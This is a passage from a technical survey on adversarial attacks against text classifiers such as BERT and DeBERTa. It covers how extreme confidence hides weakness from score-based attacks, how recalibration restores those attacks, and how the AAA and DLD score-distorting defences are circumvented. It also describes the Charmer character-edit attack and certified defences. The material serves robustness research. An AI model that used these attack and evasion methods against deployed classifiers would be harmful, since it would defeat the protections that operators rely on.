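| The sentence without "clever" | 1.32 | 0.79 | 1.0000 | $2.2\times10^{-29}$ |
| The sentence without "charming" | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.0000 | $3.5\times10^{-19}$ |
| "delightful" in place of "charming" | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.0000 | $4.2\times10^{-18}$ |
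| "delightful" and "smart" | −0.28 | 0.43 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 |

At the lower temperature, a computer using the usual 16 digits stores the first four probabilities of "positive" as exactly 1. Deleting a word doesn't visibly change the probability, so the attacker can only rank the words arbitrarily. No replacement for "charming" seems to lower the probability, so TextFooler leaves the word as it is. It does the same with "clever", unless a replacement flips the label by itself. The search fails, even though "A delightful film with a smart script" still gets the wrong label.

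Very high temperatures also weaken the signal, but less. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit gap is

$$\frac{dP}{dg}=\frac{P(1-P)}{T}$$

$P(1-P)$ shrinks exponentially as $T$ falls, which far outweighs the effect of dividing by a smaller $T$. As $T$ rises, $P$ approaches one half and the slope approaches $1/(4T)$. At a temperature of one million, all five probabilities of "positive" in the table would lie within a millionth of one half, but a computer could still tell them apart.

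Researchers who study image classifiers call this kind of failure gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples exist, but the gradients an attacker would follow to find them are missing or misleading. A score-based attacker, who uses changes in probability as a rough gradient, has the same problem.

### Overconfidence as a side effect of training

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that extreme model confidence does make an attack's search fail in practice. They worked mainly with DeBERTa, a later BERT-type model, on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. They attacked each model with TextFooler and three other attacks, all in their standard TextAttack versions.

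One of the hardened models was trained with Danskin's descent direction (DDi), a method from image research. Ordinary adversarial training updates the model on one worst-case alteration of each input, but several alterations may be equally bad, and an update that reduces the loss on one can increase it on another. DDi therefore generates several alterations with PGD and combines their gradients into a single direction that should reduce the loss on all of them. It then divides this combined gradient by its length, a step called gradient normalisation.

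Raina and colleagues also made the regular model overconfident or underconfident simply by changing its temperature after training. The table gives the average confidence on unaltered reviews and the accuracy under TextFooler, before and after recalibration:

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy as returned | Accuracy after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| PGD training | 97.6% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
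| Regular, made overconfident | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Regular, trained with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi training | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD training with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| Regular, made underconfident | 50.00007% | 21.0% | 21.9% |

The overconfident version of the regular model is the clearest case. It gives every text the same label as the regular model, so the same altered texts fool both. Yet its accuracy under TextFooler was three times as high, entirely because the attack's search failed to find those texts.

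DDi training looked slightly better still, but its real advantage over the regular model was within the variation between training runs. When Raina and colleagues removed gradient normalisation from DDi, average confidence fell from 99.97% to 97.0%. Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised confidence to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%. This is probably because updates normally shrink as the model fits its training texts, while normalised gradients keep pushing the logits apart.

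Normalisation had a smaller effect when DDi was trained with seven PGD steps per alteration instead of three. Recalibration lowered its accuracy under PWWS from 40.1% to 31.2% with seven steps, and from 61.1% to 23.1% with three. The regular model's accuracy was 20.4%, so the more thorough search during training gave less illusory robustness and more real protection.

The size of the illusory gain also depended on the task and the attack. On AG News, DDi training appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 88.1%, but on tweets sorted by emotion, it appeared to raise accuracy only from 5.8% to 9.9%. Under BAE on Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy appeared to rise from 31.4% to 39.2%. BAE's language model can propose words that differ in meaning from the original, so BAE may more often flip the label by changing a single word, which requires no guidance from the probabilities.

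Raina and colleagues checked that the search itself was failing by comparing how TextFooler ranked the words of each review for the regular model and for its overconfident version. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. With two labels, temperature cannot change the order of the probabilities in exact arithmetic, so the difference in ranking must come from the limited precision of the stored numbers.

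### How recalibration restores the attack

The remedy is to run the search on a rescaled copy of the model. The tester chooses a temperature using labelled, unaltered texts, as in ordinary calibration, and divides the logits by it. The attack then works with probabilities that change with each change of wording. The tester submits the altered texts to the original model. Since temperature never changes the predicted label, the original misclassifies every text that the rescaled copy misclassifies.

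This brought the accuracy of all the overconfident models in the table back to within about a point of the regular model's 17.8%. Raina and colleagues also list an overconfident ASCC model that fell from 54.3% to 15.1%. But its recalibrated figures match those of their other ASCC model to the second decimal under all four attacks. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match that closely, so this may be a copying error.

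Recalibration failed for the underconfident model, whose average confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards. Raina and colleagues explain that the fitting procedure missed a suitable temperature because the right value had to lie between 0 and 1, a narrow range for gradient descent to search. They then chose the temperature at which an attack on the validation texts succeeded most often. This made TextFooler fully effective again, reducing accuracy to 17.8%, but it required running an attack at every temperature tried. A tester who uses the first method, which takes less computation, should at least check that the average confidence has changed.

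More flexible calibration methods did worse. Platt scaling, which fits more than one parameter, left the DDi model at 38.8% accuracy under TextFooler, with a standard deviation of 32.2 points across runs. Unlike a single temperature, these methods can also change the predicted label, so a text that fools the recalibrated copy may not fool the original.

Testing with transferred examples can also miss false robustness that recalibration would reveal. When Raina and colleagues gave the DDi model the texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the regular model, it classified 52.5% correctly. That is only four points below its accuracy under direct attack and far above the 18.4% after recalibration. The examples transferred poorly even though the two models have the same architecture.

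Ordinary adversarial training did not produce the illusion of robustness. Recalibration changed accuracy under TextFooler by less than a tenth of a point for PGD, FreeLB and ASCC without gradient normalisation, and for a model trained on character edits. This is some reassurance about the 2021 benchmark, which tested the first three without recalibration. However, these methods gave DeBERTa little protection in this experiment. FreeLB reached 19.5% accuracy under attack, and ASCC did worse than the regular model.

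### What a query-only evaluator can recover

Raina and colleagues assume that the tester can read the logits. Someone who receives only probabilities can often do the same, because the logarithm of each probability equals the scaled logit minus a constant shared by all labels. The evaluator can therefore apply a new temperature $T_a$ directly to the returned probabilities:

$$P'(c)=\frac{P(c)^{1/T_a}}{\sum_i P(i)^{1/T_a}}$$

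In the example, $T_a=50$ cancels the temperature of 0.02. Raising $4.2\times10^{-18}$ to the power of $1/50$ gives 0.45, and $1/(1+0.45)$ gives the original 0.69. The evaluator can fit $T_a$ on labelled texts, using one query per text.

This works only if the evaluator receives the small probabilities as well as the large one. A computer can store much smaller differences between numbers near zero than between numbers near 1, so the probability of "negative" still differs between "delightful" and the original word when the probability of "positive" no longer does. If the model returns only the probability of its chosen label, the evaluator gets 1 every time and cannot recover anything.

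Rounding has a similar effect. With four decimals, any probability below 0.00005 becomes zero, so the attacker can't distinguish between logit gaps larger than about $9.9\,T$. At a temperature of 1, few texts have a gap that large. At 0.02, the limit is only 0.2. The original sentence has a gap of 2.75, so the attacker would have to get almost to the decision boundary before seeing any change. Underconfident models also lose information to rounding. At a temperature of one million, every probability in the example rounds to 0.5000.

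An evaluator who sees only labels has no confidence scores to recalibrate. High accuracy under a score-based attack is then weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have failed for lack of information. The evaluator can try transferred examples or a label-only attack, but someone with the logits can test more directly whether the attack failed because the model is robust or because of its output format.

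### Votes in place of scores

SAFER, a defence in the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, has outputs that are hard to recalibrate for a similar reason. It combines the results for many reworded copies of a text, 100 in the tests on AG News. Li and colleagues normally averaged the copies' logits, but in a separate experiment they counted the label predicted for each copy as a vote and returned the share of votes as the probability. Under TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy was 31.8% with averaged logits and 78.6% with votes. Its accuracy on unaltered texts was 94.3% with either method.

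A vote discards each copy's confidence. Since the copies differ only slightly, they nearly always agree, and the returned probability stays at or near 1 until an alteration changes the label of some copies. With 100 votes, the probability can change only in steps of 0.01. An attacker who replaces one word and lowers the logit gap of every copy may therefore see no change in that probability. Li and colleagues conclude that voting in effect forces a score-based attacker to work from labels alone.

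Their results for RanMASK, which hides random words in each copy, support this explanation. With 5% of the words hidden, the copies were nearly identical, and voting raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.5% to 68.6%. With 90% hidden, the copies had far less in common, and voting raised accuracy only from 37.9% to 47.9%. If voting mainly made the classifier itself more robust, we would not expect it to help most when the copies are most alike.

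Still, voting ensembles are a less certain case than the overconfident model. Averaging and voting can produce different labels for the same text, so a text that fools one version may not fool the other. A tester with full access could attack the averaged-logit version and submit the altered texts to the voting version, but Li and colleagues do not report doing this. They found no effective attacks on voting ensembles in the 2021 literature and recommend averaged logits for anyone who wants to show that a defence works.

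Wang and Lin cite a label-only attack on text from earlier in 2021, but Li and colleagues did not test voting against it. It is unclear how far this or a later label-only attack would reduce the 78.6%. Wang and Lin's benchmark, published in January 2025, used only TextFooler and TextBugger and included no voting defence. OpenAttack, the other widely used library besides TextAttack, covers attacks only up to 2020, so a tester who relies on the standard tools is still likely to use a score-based search.

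### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also proposed a defence based on temperature. The developer divides the logits by a large $T$ during training, then uses the model at the normal temperature of 1. The high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, so the model has to push its logits much further apart to fit the training labels. A wider gap might be harder for an attacker to close, and a tester couldn't undo it by changing a setting because it would be part of the model's weights.

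The method also makes the finished model extremely confident, which misleads score-based attacks. DeBERTa trained at temperature 200 had 56.6% accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under TextFooler before recalibration and 26.8% after. The same model trained at temperature 1 had 18.8% after recalibration. So the method really improved accuracy under attack by eight points, but nearly four-fifths of the apparent improvement disappeared after recalibration.

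The real improvement did not appear on every dataset. On AG News, training at a temperature of 20 lowered recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With about a tenth of the training data, however, the same temperature raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%. Raina and colleagues do not know why this dataset behaves differently.

Wang and Lin included the method in their benchmark as TTSO, with a training temperature of 10. It beat PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT by a wide margin. These are the results for BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews:

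| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under TextFooler | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 90 |
| PGD | 92.6% | 8.7% | 99 |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 99 |
| TA-VAT | 92.6% | 10.7% | 104 |
| TTSO | 91.7% | 41.6% | 148 |

Wang and Lin attribute TTSO's lead to better calibration and say that it counteracts the illusion of robustness. But they describe no recalibration at test time, and they ran the attacks with TextAttack's default settings. Raina and colleagues' results show that a model trained at a high temperature needs recalibration more than most. The higher number of queries does not show whether TTSO is actually more robust, because a search without guidance also uses more queries before it fails.

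Both teams tested BERT on Rotten Tomatoes with a training temperature of 10, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much recalibration might matter. Wang and Lin report that TTSO raised accuracy under TextFooler from 3.9% to 35.3%, a gain of 31 percentage points. Raina and colleagues report a gain of five points after recalibration, from 21.0% to 25.9%. The undefended models scored so differently that other settings must have differed too, but most of the gain Wang and Lin report for TTSO could well be false.

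The ranking of the defences may or may not hold after recalibration. In Raina and colleagues' experiments with DeBERTa, training at a temperature of 200 still beat PGD and FreeLB by about seven points after recalibration. But in Wang and Lin's test of BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, PGD training added nine points, so PGD would be the better defence there if TTSO's real gain was only five. The benchmark therefore does not establish that TTSO is better. TTSO does have an advantage in training time, since it lengthened the training of RoBERTa on SST-2 by about 10%, while PGD made it more than six times as long.

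The same doubt applies to TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own variant, which had 43.3% accuracy in the SST-2 test. It adds half the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty, to the training temperature. With two labels the entropy is at most 1, so the temperature rises by at most 0.5, to 10.5. That is unlikely to change a model's robustness much, and the 1.6-point difference from TTSO could be due to chance.

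### Defences that distort scores on purpose

Some developers mislead score-based attackers deliberately. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that attackers on a deployed model see only its outputs, and that score-based attacks need the fewest queries. On CIFAR-10 photographs, these attacks can halve a classifier's accuracy within 100 queries, while label-only attacks usually need thousands. A service can't just hide its scores, because its users need to know how confident a prediction is. Chen and colleagues therefore change the scores slightly, but acknowledge that this does not improve worst-case robustness.

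The AAA defence leaves the label unchanged and alters the gap between the two highest logits. It divides the possible gaps into intervals and reverses the order within each one, so that a larger true gap is reported as a smaller one. With intervals of length 6, a true gap of 5 becomes 1, and a true gap of 2 becomes 4. An attacker who reduces the true gap from 5 to 2 has moved closer to the decision boundary, but sees the gap grow from 1 to 4 and rejects the change. AAA also brings the confidence of the top label close to a calibrated value, so its scores stay useful, unlike those of an overconfident model. An evaluator who checked only the average confidence would not notice anything wrong.

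On CIFAR-10, a network with AAA kept 80.6% accuracy after the Square attack made 2,500 queries per image, compared with 67.4% for the best adversarially trained network. AAA needed no retraining, whereas Chen and colleagues note that adversarial training can lower accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images by more than ten percentage points.

An attacker who knows about AAA can get around much of it. Against the version just described, the attacker only has to look for larger gaps instead of smaller ones. Chen and colleagues' second version returns a gap that follows a wave around the true one, so neither direction is always right. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) attacks this version by looking for smaller gaps until the search stalls, then for larger ones until it stalls again, and so on. This change reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%.

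Fu and colleagues designed a defence, DLD, to resist this tactic. They argue that any smooth distortion leaves ranges where the attacker can rely on one direction, so DLD cuts each interval into thin strips. The returned gap moves in the same direction as the true one in every other strip, and in the opposite direction in the rest. In one of their settings, true gaps of 7, 6 and 5 become 0.3, 6.6 and 0.9. The attacker cannot tell which kind of strip a result came from, so it cannot tell whether a change helped. Fu and colleagues report that DLD outperformed AAA on ImageNet even under the strongest adaptive attack they tried.

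That result depends on whether the adaptive attacks were strong enough. Chen and colleagues had also claimed that the wave version of AAA would withstand attackers who adapted to it. A temperature does not undo either defence, because both change the order of the gaps as well as their size. But Fu and colleagues point out that DLD does not affect label-only attacks, since it never changes a label. It also does not affect examples built entirely on another model.

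Making an attack harder can still be worthwhile. If a spammer needs thousands of queries per message instead of dozens, the operator has more chance to notice and the spammer may give up. However, both teams tested only image classifiers, and the extra effort needed to attack a text classifier depends on how well label-only and transfer attacks work on text. The protection also disappears if an attacker obtains the weights, or if another developer uses the same classifier without the distorted scores.

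AAA's 80.6% and the adversarially trained network's 67.4% measure different things. Adversarial training changes how a network labels altered photographs, so some of its benefit remains no matter what the attacker can see, while AAA helps only against attackers who rely on the scores. A developer can combine the two, but only a test that attacks the true logits will show how robust the underlying model is.

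## Training on word substitutions and testing on character edits, and the reverse

Adversarial training on one word-substitution attack protected best against others that tried similar words. Character edits produce misspellings such as "charmnig", which no synonym table contains, so they better test whether this training teaches a classifier anything general. In the experiments so far, training on either type of attack helped little or not at all against the other.

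### Edit distance and tokenisation

The usual measure of a character edit is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. "Clevr" and "c1ever" are each one edit away from "clever". "Charmnig" is two edits from "charming", because swapping two neighbouring letters takes two replacements. "Smart" is six edits from "clever", although replacing one with the other is a single change in a word-substitution attack.

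For two strings $S$ and $S'$, the distance is

$$d(S,S')=\begin{cases}|S| & \text{if } S' \text{ is empty}\\ |S'| & \text{if } S \text{ is empty}\\ d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}) & \text{if the first characters match}\\ 1+\min\{d(S_{2:},S'),\; d(S,S'_{2:}),\; d(S_{2:},S'_{2:})\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $|S|$ is the length of $S$, and $S_{2:}$ is $S$ without its first character. The three terms in the last line stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement.

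A small edit distance can still mean a large change in what the model receives. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, write a text classifier as

$$f(S)=\hat f\big(G(S)\,T\big)$$

Here $G$ is the tokeniser, $T$ is a table with one vector for each token, and $\hat f$ is the neural network. Replacing a word with a synonym usually swaps one row of the table for another. If a misspelling splits the word into fragments such as "charm", "ni" and "g", the network receives three vectors instead of one, and every later word moves two places along. Training on shifted embeddings lowers the loss only for sequences of the original length, so it doesn't cover this longer sequence, however large the permitted shifts are.

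### How Charmer searches

Abad Rocamora and colleagues built a score-based attack on character edits, called Charmer. An edit can change any character or insert one into any gap, including the gaps at the two ends, so a text with $n$ characters has $2n+1$ positions. Charmer repeats three steps:

1. It puts a space in each position in turn, queries the model, and records how far the score of the correct label falls relative to the best wrong label. If the position already holds a space, it deletes that space.
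2. It takes the 20 positions with the largest effect and tries every character of the alphabet in each of them, as well as deletion.
3. It keeps the edit that helps most. If the label has flipped, it stops. Otherwise it ranks the positions again in the edited text.

The film-review sentences in SST-2 have an average of 214 positions where a character can be edited, and their alphabet has 55 characters. This allows up to 12,000 possible single edits, of which Charmer tries about 1,330 in each round. Charmer fooled a regular BERT on every sentence the model had classified correctly, with an average of 1.47 edits. TextFooler succeeded on 95.2% of these sentences, and its texts differed from the originals by an average of 17 character edits.

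Charmer makes an average of 1.47 edits per sentence and needs roughly 2,000 queries, about twice what the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues would allow for a 20-word sentence. A faster version, which examines only the best position in each round, needs fewer than 500 queries and also fooled BERT every time. The researchers also prompted Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, to classify texts, and the faster version fooled it on 93.5% to 97.1% of texts across three tasks.

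*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) later tested small convolutional classifiers on every possible one-character edit, so its results can be used to check how many adversarial examples Charmer misses. On AG News, 62.07% of the items withstood every edit, and Charmer's estimate was 62.20%. The two figures differed by less than 0.2 percentage points on every dataset. On these models, Charmer therefore rarely counts an item as robust to one-character edits when it isn't, though BERT might be harder to search.

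### A model trained on word substitutions

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared word-level and character-level adversarial training using BERT and SST-2. For word-level training they used TextGrad, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. For character-level training they used Charmer, limited to one edit. In both cases they minimised the TRADES objective, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the prediction changes between the original and altered text. They trained each model for one pass over the data, from five random starting points.

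The success rates below are for Charmer with one edit and for TextFooler. The last two columns are calculated from the others:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Success of one character edit | Success of TextFooler | Accuracy under one character edit | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% | 33.3% | 4.5% |
| TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% | 26.4% | 23.2% |
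| Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% | 69.5% | 4.2% |

TextGrad training reduced TextFooler's success rate by 24 points but raised that of character edits by 3.32 points, from 64.02% to 67.34%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude from this that word-level training weakens a model against character edits. The evidence is thin, because the 67.34% rate varied by 4.87 points between training runs. The regular model also seems to be the ready-made one from TextAttack, since both have the same accuracy and the same success rate under TextFooler, so its training may have differed from the TextGrad model's in other ways. The safer conclusion is that TextGrad training gave no protection against character edits.

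Accuracy under character edits fell more clearly, from 33.3% to 26.4%. Most of this drop occurred because the hardened model misclassifies more sentences before any attack. If the attack's success rate had stayed at 64.02%, accuracy under character edits would still have fallen to 29.1%. The course of training fits this explanation. Accuracy without attack and under character edits rose for about 400 steps and then declined together, while accuracy under TextFooler kept rising throughout.

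Charmer training had the opposite effect. It reduced the success of a single character edit by more than two-thirds but did not change TextFooler's success. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half as much as TextGrad training did. The 20.3% applies to an attacker limited to one edit, as in training, whereas Charmer at full strength may make ten edits to a sentence.

### Typo correctors and the limits on the attacker

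A developer could instead leave the classifier alone and clean up the text first. Goyal and colleagues remark that a spell-checker catches many character edits, which reflects a common view that character attacks are easy to stop. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two stronger versions of this defence on SST-2. One is a word recogniser by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), a neural network that predicts the intended word for each misspelling. The other is the robust encodings of Jones and colleagues (2020), which group similarly spelled words and give the classifier only the group, so that most typos make no difference.

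The original tests of both defences had restricted the attacker in five ways. The attacker could not edit the same word twice, change a word's first or last character, or touch a word of fewer than four characters, and could use only lower-case English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer under all five limits, then lifted them one at a time:

| Limits on Charmer | Success against the word recogniser | Success against robust encodings |
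|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| All except the ban on editing a word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All except the minimum word length | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| All except the ban on changing the last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| All except the ban on changing the first character | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| All except lower-case letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Letting the attacker use characters other than lower-case letters was enough to raise the success rate against robust encodings from 0.96% to 98.09%. The attacker could then insert spaces and punctuation, and both defences treat any text between two spaces as a word. When Charmer replaced the "a" in "charming" with a space, the word recogniser turned "ch rming" into "cold running", so the classifier received a sentence without any form of "charming".

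The start of the paper compares 0.96% for earlier character attacks with 100% for Charmer, both against robust encodings. The fuller results show that both numbers come from Charmer, the 0.96% with all five limits and the 100% with none. The 98.09% comes from a third setting, with four of the limits in force. Attributing the 0.96% to earlier attacks is misleading because, according to the same paper, neither DeepWordBug nor TextBugger obeys these limits.

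The limits were set because people can usually read a word whose inner letters are wrong, while a change to the first letter may produce a different word. Within these limits, robust encodings worked very well, and the low attack success rate reflects real robustness rather than a failed search. But the defence protects only a small region $\mathcal{S}$, which excludes edits as ordinary as a misplaced space. It also lowered accuracy without attack from 92.4% to 83.9%, a larger loss than Charmer training caused.

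### A model trained on character edits

The study of extreme confidence by Raina and colleagues contains an experiment in the other direction. They added texts altered by DeepWordBug to the training data of a DeBERTa model for Rotten Tomatoes reviews, then attacked the model with DeepWordBug and three word-substitution attacks. The table gives accuracy, with two other hardened models for comparison:

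| Training | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 31.4% |
| DeepWordBug examples | 87.1% | 37.4% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 34.7% |
| PGD on embeddings | 88.2% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| ASCC (synonym hull) | 87.8% | 26.8% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 33.6% |

Training on character edits raised accuracy by 17.3 points under DeepWordBug, but only by 4.5 under TextFooler, 5.7 under PWWS and 3.4 under BAE. The three smaller gains are each a little over twice the variation between training runs, so they are probably real. Extreme confidence does not explain them, since recalibration hardly changed this model's accuracy under TextFooler.

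Surprisingly, the model trained on misspellings did better than ASCC under all three word-substitution attacks, even though ASCC trains inside the hull of each word's synonyms. PGD beat the misspelling-trained model only under PWWS, by less than a point. In this experiment, training on real text altered by the wrong type of attack worked about as well as training on shifted vectors, although none of the methods gave much protection.

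Raina and colleagues' result with DeepWordBug is evidence about query-only attackers, although they describe the attack as white-box. The TextAttack version they used ranks words by the model's scores, without gradients. Gao and colleagues also presented the attack as black-box when they introduced it in 2018, in *Black-Box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*.

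Charmer training gave no such benefit against TextFooler, possibly because its examples change fewer words. DeepWordBug, like TextFooler, edits the most important words first. A model trained on DeepWordBug examples often sees several of these words garbled at once, so it has to learn to use the rest of the sentence, which should also help when an attacker replaces those words. Charmer's training examples contain only one edit, so the model can still rely on most of the words it relied on before. Neither team tested this explanation, and the two experiments also used different models and datasets.

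### Training on both families

If each kind of training protects mainly against its own family of edits, a developer can train on both, since $\mathcal{S}$ in the min-max objective can include character edits as well as word substitutions. But an attacker can also combine the two in one text, as in "A delightful film with a clevr script". Unless the training attack does the same, the model is trained on each kind only separately.

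Bespalov and colleagues got encouraging results by training a toxic-language filter on attacks from both families. This protected the filter well against an unseen mixture of the same edits in tweets, but somewhat reduced recall. Their experiment doesn't show how much each family contributed, and the comparison by Abad Rocamora and colleagues includes no model trained on both. Neither study establishes which kind of robustness a developer should aim for.

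It is also hard to predict how much training on both character edits and word substitutions would lower accuracy on unaltered text. On SST-2, Charmer training lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and TextGrad training by 11.5, so a BERT model trained on both would score about 76% if the losses added up. They may not, and milder methods lower accuracy less. Training on DeepWordBug examples lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 1.8 points, and training on A2T, Yoo and Qi's word-substitution attack, slightly raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB. A useful experiment would be to train the same model on each family alone and on both together, with the same number of altered texts, and then test all three versions on mixed edits.

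Some recent work concentrates on one family of attacks. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), whose title refers to images and text, hardens the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For text, it trains on character edits alone because word changes are more likely to alter the meaning. This is a sensible way to keep the training labels correct, but the model may or may not resist word substitutions, which this training doesn't include.

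### Guarantees counted in words

Certified defences can cover both word substitutions and character edits if they count edits in whole words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) defines an edit as inserting, deleting or replacing one word. "Charmnig" and "delightful" are then each one edit away from "charming", and "ch rming" is two edits away, because it replaces one word and inserts another. A guarantee for two edits covers any of these changes, and any mixture of them that totals at most two edits.

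CERT-ED makes many copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with probability $p$, classifies the copies and returns the most common label. Suppose that an attacker replaces $r$ words. A copy that drops all $r$ of them is the same as it would have been without the attack, and this happens to a share $p^r$ of the copies. At worst, the remaining $1-p^r$ all switch from the correct label to its closest rival. If the shares of the vote for these two labels are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the prediction cannot change as long as

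$$\mu_1-\mu_2 > 2\,(1-p^r)$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the attacker also inserts and deletes words. With $p=0.9$ and a vote of 95% to 5%, the guarantee covers five edits, and even a unanimous vote would raise that only to six. Because the defence estimates the vote shares from a few thousand copies, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

They applied the method to RoBERTa. SpamAssassin is a collection of emails, and LUN and SatNews are collections of reliable and unreliable news:

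| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Words deleted | Median edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 80% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 90% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 90% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 90% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 95% | 8 |

CERT-ED loses little accuracy except on IMDB, and on SpamAssassin and LUN the typical text gets the largest guarantee it can give. But the guarantees are small compared with real attacks. TextFooler changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review, while the median guarantee for IMDB covers two. CERT-ED may still resist attacks that exceed its guarantee, but only testing can show whether it does. In 38 of 50 such tests, it kept higher accuracy than RanMASK, a defence that hides words at random and certifies only against replacements.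 The results were more mixed for attacks that insert or delete words, although CERT-ED's guarantee, unlike RanMASK's, covers those edits.

Increasing the deletion rate makes the guarantee larger but leaves the classifier less to read, which is a bigger problem for short texts. *AdaptDel*, by Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), therefore lets the rate rise with the length of the text:

$$p(x)=\max\left(p_{\min},\;1-\frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

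When the rate is above its minimum, the classifier sees about $k$ tokens of every text, regardless of length. Combined with a refinement that chooses the rate separately for texts of different lengths, this covered more than 50% more edits on average. Accuracy without attack was at most two points lower than with CERT-ED or RanMASK.

Huang and colleagues also report that the number of altered texts covered by the median guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit in the CERT-ED results multiplies the number of covered texts by several million. AdaptDel counts edits in tokens, so one typo can use up three of the covered edits if the tokeniser splits the misspelled word into three pieces.

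Counting edits this way does not account for meaning. A two-word guarantee for a positive review requires the model to keep classifying it as positive even if someone inserts "not" or replaces "charming" with "dull". Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be why IMDB lost the most accuracy, since one word can decide the sentiment of a review but rarely the topic of a news item. They acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for changes that preserve meaning.

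### Guarantees counted in characters

A guarantee in character edits fits typos more closely and rules out most changes to a different word, but it is much harder to obtain. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher's method, LipsLev, uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes by one unit. Let $g(S)$ be the gap between the scores of the correct label and its closest rival. If

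$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le L\,d(S,S')$$

for all texts, then each edit can reduce the gap by at most $L$, and no attacker can flip the label with fewer than $g(S)/L$ edits. The method calculates a constant for each layer of the network and multiplies them together. During training it divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps $L$ at or below 1. Checking a text then takes a single run of the model, and the result is certain.

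LipsLev's guarantees reduce accuracy. Its best model for AG News classified 74.8% of items correctly without attack. The method could guarantee 38.8% of all items against one character edit and 13.9% against two. For the same model, the exhaustive test found that 62.1% of items resisted every possible one-character edit, so the guarantee misses more than a third of the robust items. On SST-2, no version of the model exceeded 70% accuracy without attack, and at most 18.7% of sentences had a guarantee for one edit. BERT trained on Charmer has no guarantee, but its accuracy was still about 69.5% when Charmer attacked it with one edit.

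Shorter texts were harder to certify, as expected when the number of edits is fixed, because one wrong character matters more in a short text. In the word-substitution tests by Meng and colleagues, longer texts were more vulnerable, but the attacker could usually change more words in them. Whether length helps the defender therefore depends partly on how the test limits the attacker.

LipsLev works only for convolutional networks that read single characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three main reasons why it does not extend to models like BERT. Changing one character can change the tokeniser's output abruptly, so the method would need a Lipschitz constant for the tokeniser too. Removing the tokeniser does not help, because transformers classify texts poorly when they read single characters. Standard transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant. In July 2026, the review *Lipschitz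 Continuity in Deep Learning* still described LipsLev as a method for convolutional text classifiers. A developer who wants a guarantee for a transformer can count edits in words or tokens, as CERT-ED and AdaptDel do, but a typo then counts the same as a change of meaning.

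## Detectors tested on attack types left out of their training

A developer who trains a model on both word substitutions and character edits will still have missed some kinds of attack. A held-out design estimates how well a model would perform against them. The developer lists the attack types they know of, trains one model on some of them and another on all of them, and tests both on every type. The types left out of the first model's training stand in for attacks that nobody foresaw.

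The fully hardened model is there for comparison. Suppose that the partly hardened model catches 80% of spam messages altered in a way it never trained on. If the fully hardened model also catches 80%, the alteration is simply hard to deal with, and leaving it out of training cost nothing. If the fully hardened model catches 99%, the omission cost 19 points. A regular model, without adversarial training, shows how much there was to gain. If $a_0$, $a_p$ and $a_f$ are the accuracies of the regular, partly hardened and fully hardened models on a held-out alteration, then

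$$\text{gap}=a_f-a_p,\qquad \text{share of the benefit carried over}=\frac{a_p-a_0}{a_f-a_0}$$

A small gap can mean either that the training carried over or that the alteration did little harm to begin with. The share distinguishes these cases unless $a_f-a_0$ is so small that it is mostly due to chance.

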